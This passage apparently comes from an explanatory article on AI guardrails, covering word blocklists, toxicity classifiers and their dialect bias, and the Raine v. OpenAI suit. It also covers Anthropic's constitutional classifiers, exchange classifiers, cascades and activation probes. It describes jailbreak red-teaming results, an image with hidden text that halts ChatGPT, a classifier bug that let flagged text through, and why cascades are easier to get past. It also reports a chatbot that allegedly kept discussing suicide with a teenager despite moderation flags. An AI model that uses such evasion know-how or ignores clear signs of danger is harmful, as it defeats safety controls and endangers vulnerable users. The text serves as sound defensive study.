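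The filter blocked far too much for the names it covered. It removed true statements about Hood along with false ones, and a student could not have asked for a summary of Zittrain's published work. It also affected everyone else with the same name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of the Ars Technica article, describes a way to exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of an equation. ChatGPT read the name and stopped, and a user who hadn't noticed the type would not have known why. Anyone who knows what is on such a list can use it to interrupt the system, and the list is easy to discover when it blocks openly.

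OpenAI soon removed the block on "David Mayer". The other names still triggered an error in early December 2024, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, and OpenAI did not explain why. The model could still make up crimes about people who had not complained. A short written refusal would have been an easy improvement over the error, because users would have known what had happened and could have continued the conversation.

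### Health questions in Google Search

An override that checks only the input has a different weakness. Google Search shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results. In January 2026 a Guardian investigation found that some of them gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so people with serious liver disease might believe they were healthy. Google then removed the AI answers for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests, according to The Guardian's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* (2026). Gizmodo tried both searches two days later and found no AI answers (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026).

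Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that Google had switched off AI Overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly different versions of the same questions could still trigger an AI answer. Those answers did not necessarily repeat the misleading numbers, but the override gave no protection if they did.

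Listing phrases works badly for questions because the same question can be worded in many ways, while a person's name has perhaps two or three forms. A user asking about liver tests can begin with "what is", "what's" or nothing, ask for a "normal", "healthy" or "typical" result, call it a "range", "level" or "value", and write "liver blood tests", "liver function tests" or "LFTs". Those choices alone give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 phrasings, not counting spelling mistakes.

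Google could have blocked answers to every search that mentions the liver, but this would also have removed accurate answers about where the liver is. That might have been acceptable for a few weeks, since people would still have seen the ordinary search results.

### The word list behind C4

Engineers have also used blocklists to filter the text from which models learn. This filtering happens before the model exists, so it is not a guardrail in the usual sense, but it provides much better data on what a word list removes. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that researchers used to train the language model T5, among others. Its creators discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

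For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the word list and compared the two versions. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. The researchers read 50 of the discarded pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

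Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each page was written in.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These labels are rough. A statistical model trained on tweets and US census data assigned them, and it may have classed some pages as African American English partly because they contained a listed word. Some words on the list are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence. Still, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is too large to dismiss as a labelling error.

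African American English made up only 0.07% of the final pages in C4, but the list was not the main reason. Working backward from the removal rates in the table gives a share of about 0.11% before the list was applied, so this variety was already very scarce.

The list also removed a disproportionate number of long pages. It removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of all the text, so the pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. A rule that discards a whole page for one listed word tends to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain one. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, and such words are spread evenly, the rule removes about 5% of 500-word pages and 39% of 5,000-word pages.

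Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text for training, and their evidence supports them. The same list may have been adequate for search suggestions, where a false positive removes one suggestion, but when it is used to filter training text, a false positive removes a whole document. Nobody seems to have reconsidered the entries before reusing the list for this purpose.

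Using the same list to filter both training data and output would also make the output filter a weak guardrail. The listed words hardly appear in C4, so a model trained on it will rarely write them. Most of the offensive text it does produce won't contain those words, so the filter will miss it.

### Why lists grow

Lists remain popular because they need almost no compute, they take effect at once, and anyone with access to them can see exactly what they forbid. Rules about wording are also among the few that engineers can enforce without exception, because a program can check the wording completely. Replacing a list with a learned classifier can introduce biases against some dialects.

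Being able to read a list is less useful as the list gets longer. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million adult websites, which schools also use to restrict internet access. People and automated programs add to the list, and it changes two or three times a week. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need about five years of full-time work to check it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses a list of 4.6 million sites and a score that gives more weight to worse words in a page's address. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks whole sites when a small share of their pages contain banned expressions, and acknowledges that the resulting list includes many harmless sites.

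Short lists can also be carelessly made. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that one user found the app would not search a private photo library for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". A search for "hemp" still brought up the cannabis pictures. If the block works on the words themselves, it would also stop a carpenter from searching for photos of woodworking joints, and anyone could get around it by using a synonym that isn't on the list.

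Companies have little reason to remove an entry from a word list. Even if Google privately tested the gorilla label on millions of photographs and found no mistakes, restoring it would bring the company little benefit, and a single mistake afterwards would be widely reported. A needless entry mostly affects users who can't find a picture, and few of them will know that a list is the reason.

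## Toxicity and moderation classifiers, from 2017

A word list misses "Everyone would be happier if you left" because each word in the sentence is harmless. A classifier might catch the sentence because it learns from whole comments that people have judged. From 2017, any website could use such a classifier for free, and similar models later became a common guardrail for chatbots.

### From labelled comments to a guardrail

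To build a toxicity classifier, developers ask several people to label each comment in a collection as toxic or harmless. The raters often disagree. If seven out of ten call a comment toxic, developers may train the model on either the majority's label or the fraction, 0.7.

A website might delete new comments whose classifier scores reach its threshold, hold them for a moderator or ask the writers to rephrase.

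The harm a classifier's error does can depend on how a website uses the scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) consider a model that gives a high score to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, its users can hardly discuss gay people. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear sooner, which is unfair to the other commenters. If the site publishes each checked batch all at once, the error may have no effect on the commenters.

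### Perspective

In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a service that other programs could call over the internet. A website sent it a comment and received a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insults and threats. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. Researchers used it too. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training text.

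Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The raters' instructions let them label a comment toxic if it met either half of that definition, so Perspective learned a broader definition of toxicity than the one its users read.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how often language models produce toxic text, reports an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective's model, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. This figure presumably applies only to comments like those in the training data, which came from Wikipedia and news sites. Hartmann and colleagues cite much worse results elsewhere. For example, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text,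 a limit its documentation did not mention, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long comment.

*RealToxicityPrompts* treats the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real website has that many. Suppose the score t is the correct probability for that balanced dataset. If a share p of a website's comments are toxic, and the toxic and harmless ones otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the probability that a comment with score t is toxic is

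tp / (tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)).

On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 then means a 50% chance that the comment is toxic, and on a site where 1% are toxic, it means about 8%. A threshold that works well on one site may therefore cause mostly false alarms on another.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only about 200 went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues add that the number of texts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and that a published ranking of 37 language models changed. Many of the largest drops in score were for texts with non-American names or technical words such as "Bitcoin", so the later version was probably better.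 But a website that had tuned its threshold on the old version would have ended up with a different guardrail without changing anything.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, since nobody outside the company will be able to run the model after the shutdown.

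### Identity terms and dialect

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published one of the first studies of how such classifiers go wrong. They examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rather than the live Perspective service. Early versions had given unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

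0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%.

A model that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would have been right on most of these comments. Its training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn to tell them from toxic ones.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the most affected terms. They tested the result on 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". The sum of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it, so the improvement came from the balance rather than the extra text. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

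This repair was easy and useful, but only partial. It also required somebody to list the affected words, which is one of the weaknesses of a blocklist.

Dialect bias is harder to repair this way because the labels may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model. One classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The other marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

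The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Most tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", so a classifier could score well by using that label freely. Anyone who checked for bias by comparing accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black speakers.

Sap and colleagues then tested the people who provide labels by asking workers to rate 1,351 tweets and telling some of them the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. Workers rated whether anyone could find each tweet offensive, on a scale where 0 means "no", 0.5 "maybe" and 1 "yes". Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 among workers without this information and 0.44 among workers given either piece of it. Part of the classifiers' bias therefore probably came from raters who did not recognise the dialect. If so, the actual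 false positive rate may have been higher than 46.3%, because some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged were also harmless.

Perspective also tended to give African American English higher toxicity scores. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, 95%. In the two labelled collections, its scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45. In two samples of ordinary tweets, the correlations with dialect and with the author's race were only about 0.05. The labelled collections contain so many swear words and insults that they exaggerate how often the bias would affect an ordinary conversation.

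### When the score becomes the target

A toxicity classifier can check a language model's output or filter its training data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tried both in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They started with a model trained on C4, a web collection whose creators had already removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. To filter the training data further, they removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above a limit and trained new models on the rest. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

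Their output filter was a conventional guardrail. The language model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and a separate classifier scored each one. The system returned the first continuation with a score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.

Welbl and colleagues then had each version write 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often Perspective gave at least one of them a toxicity score above 0.5.

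| Version | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

The two filters seem to complement each other very well, since together they reduce toxic text about as much as independent layers would. If the 25 continuations were independent draws, the figures for toxic prompts would mean that about 7.8% of single continuations were toxic without a filter, 2.1% with the training filter and 1.5% with the output filter. Multiplying the two reductions predicts 0.39% for both filters together, and the table implies about 0.33%. This calculation is rough because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to toxic text.

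However, Perspective also did the grading. It had selected the training text for one filter, and the other filter's classifier was trained on a public dataset by several of the same Jigsaw researchers. Welbl and colleagues sensibly used a separate classifier to avoid filtering and grading with the same tool, but that classifier and Perspective could still make the same mistakes. An insult that both filters and the grader missed would not appear in the table.

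They therefore asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version. The average human rating fell largely in step with Perspective's scores, so the filters did make the text less toxic. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, people considered far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger filtering. After the strongest filtering, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives. Of the texts from the strictest training filter that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

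Part of this is the base-rate effect. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic texts, and the classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless texts about gay people. Four out of five flags are right. If filtering removes 76 of the flagged toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, 24 flagged texts remain, and only 4 of them are toxic.

The example also shows why the score is a poor target. The 20 toxic texts that the classifier missed at the start remain, and a developer who wants a lower score has no reason to work on them, but can lower it by removing the harmless texts about gay people. If the developer removes every flagged text, the score reaches zero while a fifth of the original toxicity remains. The score was a reasonable measure before anyone optimised it, because toxic texts that the classifier recognised made up most of the total. Optimisation removes those texts and leaves the classifier's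 mistakes. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the score was still somewhat useful, since the human ratings fell too, but it was no longer a good guide to further improvement.

The training filter also made the language model worse at predicting text. With the strictest limit, the model did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

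The output filter seemed to do little such damage, but the usual measure may not detect it. This measure, called loss, is the average number of units of "surprise" per token when the model predicts real text, a token being a word or part of one. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't increase the loss on a text of n tokens by more than

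−ln(ε) / n per token.

A filter that rejects 99% of all texts about actresses would raise the loss on texts of 100 tokens by at most 0.046, compared with a normal loss of about 2.4. A guardrail could therefore block nearly all texts on a subject while hardly changing the standard measure of the model's quality. Counting the blocked texts by subject would reveal the problem at once.

### Why a sentiment model is a poor substitute

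Sentiment models, which many companies use to sort product reviews, estimate whether a writer's attitude to a subject is positive or negative. They are a poor substitute for a toxicity classifier because toxicity depends on how the writer treats other people. For example, "My grandmother died and I feel terrible" is negative but harmless, while "Smile, sweetheart, and let the men talk" is insulting despite its cheerful tone.

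A toxicity classifier that relies on the tone of individual words can give harmless comments high scores and toxic comments low ones. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares the Perspective classifier's scores with the judgements of study participants. Perspective gave high scores to harmless comments such as "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing". Of the harmless comments with high scores, 82% contained profanity that participants rarely found toxic. Of the toxic comments with low scores, 39% were attacks on a group and 9% were threats, including a calm, practical suggestion for killing people.

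A sentiment model would presumably make more of these errors, because it was not trained on labels that separate sad messages from cruel ones. As a guardrail on an email program, it would mostly block condolences and complaints. Lowering its threshold to catch politely worded abuse would not help much, since that abuse may score more positively than the condolences.

### Fixed categories and written policies

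Toxicity is also too narrow a category for a chatbot. Instructions for self-harm can be polite, and so can a sexual story about a child. OpenAI's moderation service, released in 2022, therefore gives separate scores for categories such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. By 2026 it had thirteen categories, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A developer can send it both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and choose a different threshold and action for each category. For example, a high score for hate might block a reply, while a high score for self-harm might replace it with a message about where to find help.

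OpenAI defines the categories, and developers can't rewrite them. The message "I'm going to kill you tonight" is usually friendly on a forum where people arrange video games, but it would be alarming on a dating site. A classifier that sees only the sentence has to give it the same score in both places. The forum can raise its threshold for violence, but it will then miss some real threats.

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, made the definition of forbidden content easier to change. Meta fine-tuned this language model to classify conversations. Its prompt contains a description of each forbidden category, followed by the conversation, and its output is either "safe" or "unsafe" plus the category that applies. A developer can edit the descriptions without training a new model, though Meta trained Llama Guard mostly on its own descriptions.

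OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, goes further in the same direction. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The gaming forum could write that threats are acceptable if they clearly refer to a match, and give a few examples of acceptable and unacceptable threats. When a verdict looks wrong, reading the reasoning may help the developer find an ambiguous sentence in the policy, although the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

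A model that reads a written policy suits rules that are new, change often or apply to only one website, because collecting thousands of labelled examples for each rule would take too long. A classifier with fixed categories is usually faster and needs less computing, and a large set of labelled examples can cover borderline cases that a page of instructions leaves out. A busy website could run a small classifier on every message and send the doubtful ones to a policy-reading model.

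The policy defines what the model should flag, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to recognise it, so a model told to flag insults may miss one that wasn't in its training text. A version of Llama Guard that screens a Llama chatbot may also miss the same things the chatbot does, because both were trained on much of the same text.

Hartmann and colleagues assessed the available replacements for Perspective in 2026 against ten requirements. Two were that users can cite a fixed version of the tool, and that its makers state what it measures and where that stops applying. No existing classifier met both. OpenAI's moderation service fails the first because developers use a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model can change without notice, as Perspective did. Models such as Llama Guard can stay fixed because developers can keep their own copies. But with these models,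 whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful, and Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompt versions no more carefully than companies tracked model versions.

This assessment covers the tools' documentation and governance, and does not compare their error rates. Governance matters in practice because one employee can edit a sentence in a policy and change how millions of messages are treated the same afternoon. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping a set of past cases with human verdicts and retesting against it after every edit. The same test would also reveal an unannounced change to a model that someone else controls.

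### Flags without action

A classifier that works as designed protects nobody if no action follows when it flags something. The family of Adam Raine alleges this failure, among other failures, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August.

According to Tech Policy Press, the suit alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the same conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The family argues that OpenAI was able to identify dangerous conversations, stop them and direct users like Adam to help, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

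If these numbers are right, the choice of threshold can't explain what happened, because even a guardrail that acted only above 90% would have had 23 occasions to act. A single flag could easily be a false alarm, but hundreds from one user are much harder to dismiss, since at a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 10,000 harmless messages would receive about five flags.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are random, but a classifier often repeats the same errors. A novelist writing about suicide might also collect hundreds of flags. The count is therefore strong evidence that the conversations were about suicide, but weaker evidence that the user was in danger. However, the *First Amended Complaint* also quotes messages in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to kill himself. Combining the flags with these messages would have left little reason to doubt that he was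 in danger.

The right response for the guardrail is less obvious. The family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm. This would stop the most dangerous answers, but going silent on someone in crisis is also risky. A guardrail could instead block information about methods, let the conversation continue, and pass repeated flags to a trained person. Contacting a parent might be right for a 16-year-old, but it might be dangerous if the parents are the cause of the teenager's distress.

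In a court response in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. In several exchanges quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT suggested getting help and then continued the conversation. Fortune (2025) likewise reports that the suit alleges the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Those suggestions came from the chatbot itself, while the 377 flags came from a separate system that, by the family's account, recorded the problem without changing the chatbot's response. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family later amended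 the complaint to accuse OpenAI of relaxing the model's own safeguards in the months before Adam's death.

The Raines filed their suit in San Francisco Superior Court. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI there, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One suit concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after Adam, and alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed their own suits on 14 October.

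According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, it was still unsettled in December whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. A central question in the coordinated suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that it is a product and that OpenAI's design decisions made it defective.

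## Classifiers against weapons and hacking misuse, from 2025

In the Raine case, the family says the moderation flags did not change the chatbot's replies. In 2025, AI companies began to put much more forceful classifiers around their most capable models, including some that can stop a reply mid-sentence. These classifiers are meant to keep people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons or to break into computer systems. People trying to do this will deliberately look for inputs that a classifier misses, so its error rate on ordinary users is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

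A jailbreak is a prompt built to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's weapons filters, Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reason that a novice needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that gets one answer in ten would leave the novice stuck. That one answer might be enough for an expert who lacks a single fact, so stopping universal jailbreaks still leaves some risk.

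### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues generated their training examples rather than collecting real conversations about making nerve gas, which are presumably scarce. They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Under the chemical weapons version, the model may list common medications and explain high-school chemistry, but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production.

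A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and inserted them into known jailbreaks, and another model generated new attacks. The researchers added harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tuned language models on all of this data to act as classifiers. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

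The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones. Without it, a classifier could learn to treat chemistry as a sign of danger, much as the model trained on Wikipedia comments learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

The 2025 system had two classifiers, and either could block an exchange. The input classifier checked the user's prompt. Because the user read the reply as the model generated it, the output classifier estimated at each token the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. The system stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold.

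This creates a small problem in training. In use, the highest score so far decides what happens, because one score above the threshold ends the reply. But if the researchers train only on the highest score, the classifier learns from just one token in each text, which makes training unstable. They therefore moved gradually from one to the other. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores at each token, the estimate at token t during training is

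(1 − w) × sₜ + w × max(s₁, ..., sₜ),

where w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. With scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and w at 0.5, the estimate at the third token is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. By the end of training it would be 0.7.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as over 3,000.

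None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a test with only one or two questions could have made the same guardrail look excellent or poor, depending on which questions it used.

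A bug in the software around the output classifier caused what first appeared, in one report, to be a universal jailbreak. The classifier detected the harmful text, but the bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, much as an interlock fails when its sensor and rule work but its actuator doesn't.

This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable in a product. The better-known figures come from a later version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure is fairly rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With rules like the early version's, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

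Sharma and colleagues tested the later, usable version on a collection of automatically assembled jailbreaks, and the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The 2025 paper's stronger test, in which people spent thousands of hours attacking the filter, covered only the earlier, unusable version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that one universal jailbreak had been found through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

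Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts with different layers switched on.

| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Training to refuse | about 14% |
| Training and input classifier | 2% |
| Training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Training the model to refuse stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped about three in four of those that remained. The starting figure of 16% is low because testers often reworded questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model gave less harmful answers.

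Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. They assume a weapons project with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates how well the guardrail protects, because a real attacker can retry a failed step with a different prompt and may manage with partial information at other steps.

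### One classifier for the prompt and the reply

Because the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier only the reply, neither could detect some attacks. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement, called an exchange classifier, that processes the prompt and reply together. It checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches as the model writes it. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

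An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

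The exchange classifier required about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model checked every reply. Anthropic wanted to use it on all traffic, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the computation.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage classifier about a third of the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 for the first stage and an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

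A cascade saves money but does not add protection the way a second independent check does. Both stages have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it, so an attack needs to get past only one, whereas in the old design either classifier could block an exchange and an attack had to get past both.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks. If either can block a request, together they miss at most 5%, and only 0.25% if their misses are independent. In a cascade, where both must flag a request to block it, they miss at least 5%, and 9.75% if their misses are independent. But a cascade can produce fewer false positives, because both stages must wrongly flag a harmless request before the user gets a refusal.

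The first stage needs a low threshold because any attack it misses never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, but they could not calibrate it on attacks that nobody had invented yet.

Paid testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but none of these produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty scheme found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's vulnerability rate was about the same as for the exchange classifier, so the company could not have predicted the experts' success from that rate.

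### Probes

When a language model processes a token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, known as activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant b:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + b.

It then converts z to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and b is −1. Then z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 73%. A real probe has many thousands of weights. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model, and was less accurate with fewer layers.

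Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. One was to average its score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, which still counts as harmless.

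The other change deals with labels that apply to a whole exchange. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same introduction to chemistry. Ordinary training would label this introduction harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's estimate towards a useless 50%. The researchers instead gave each token a weight proportional to eᶻ, where z is its averaged score. If three tokens score −3, −3 and 2, the last gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe is then penalised very little for treating the introduction as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply.

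Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. That is plausible, but a probe depends on the model's own processing of the request, so strictly speaking it does not fit SE-ML's definition of a guardrail as a mechanism "separate from the model itself". The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

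### The final system

The finished design uses the probe as the first stage. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe gives a score of 1. If the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the reply continues. If it gives 2, the final score is 1.45 and the reply stops. In the researchers' tests, this pair caught more attacks than two separate classifiers did, perhaps because the probe and the classifier made somewhat different mistakes. Those results may be slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs.

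| Design | Computation, compared with the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

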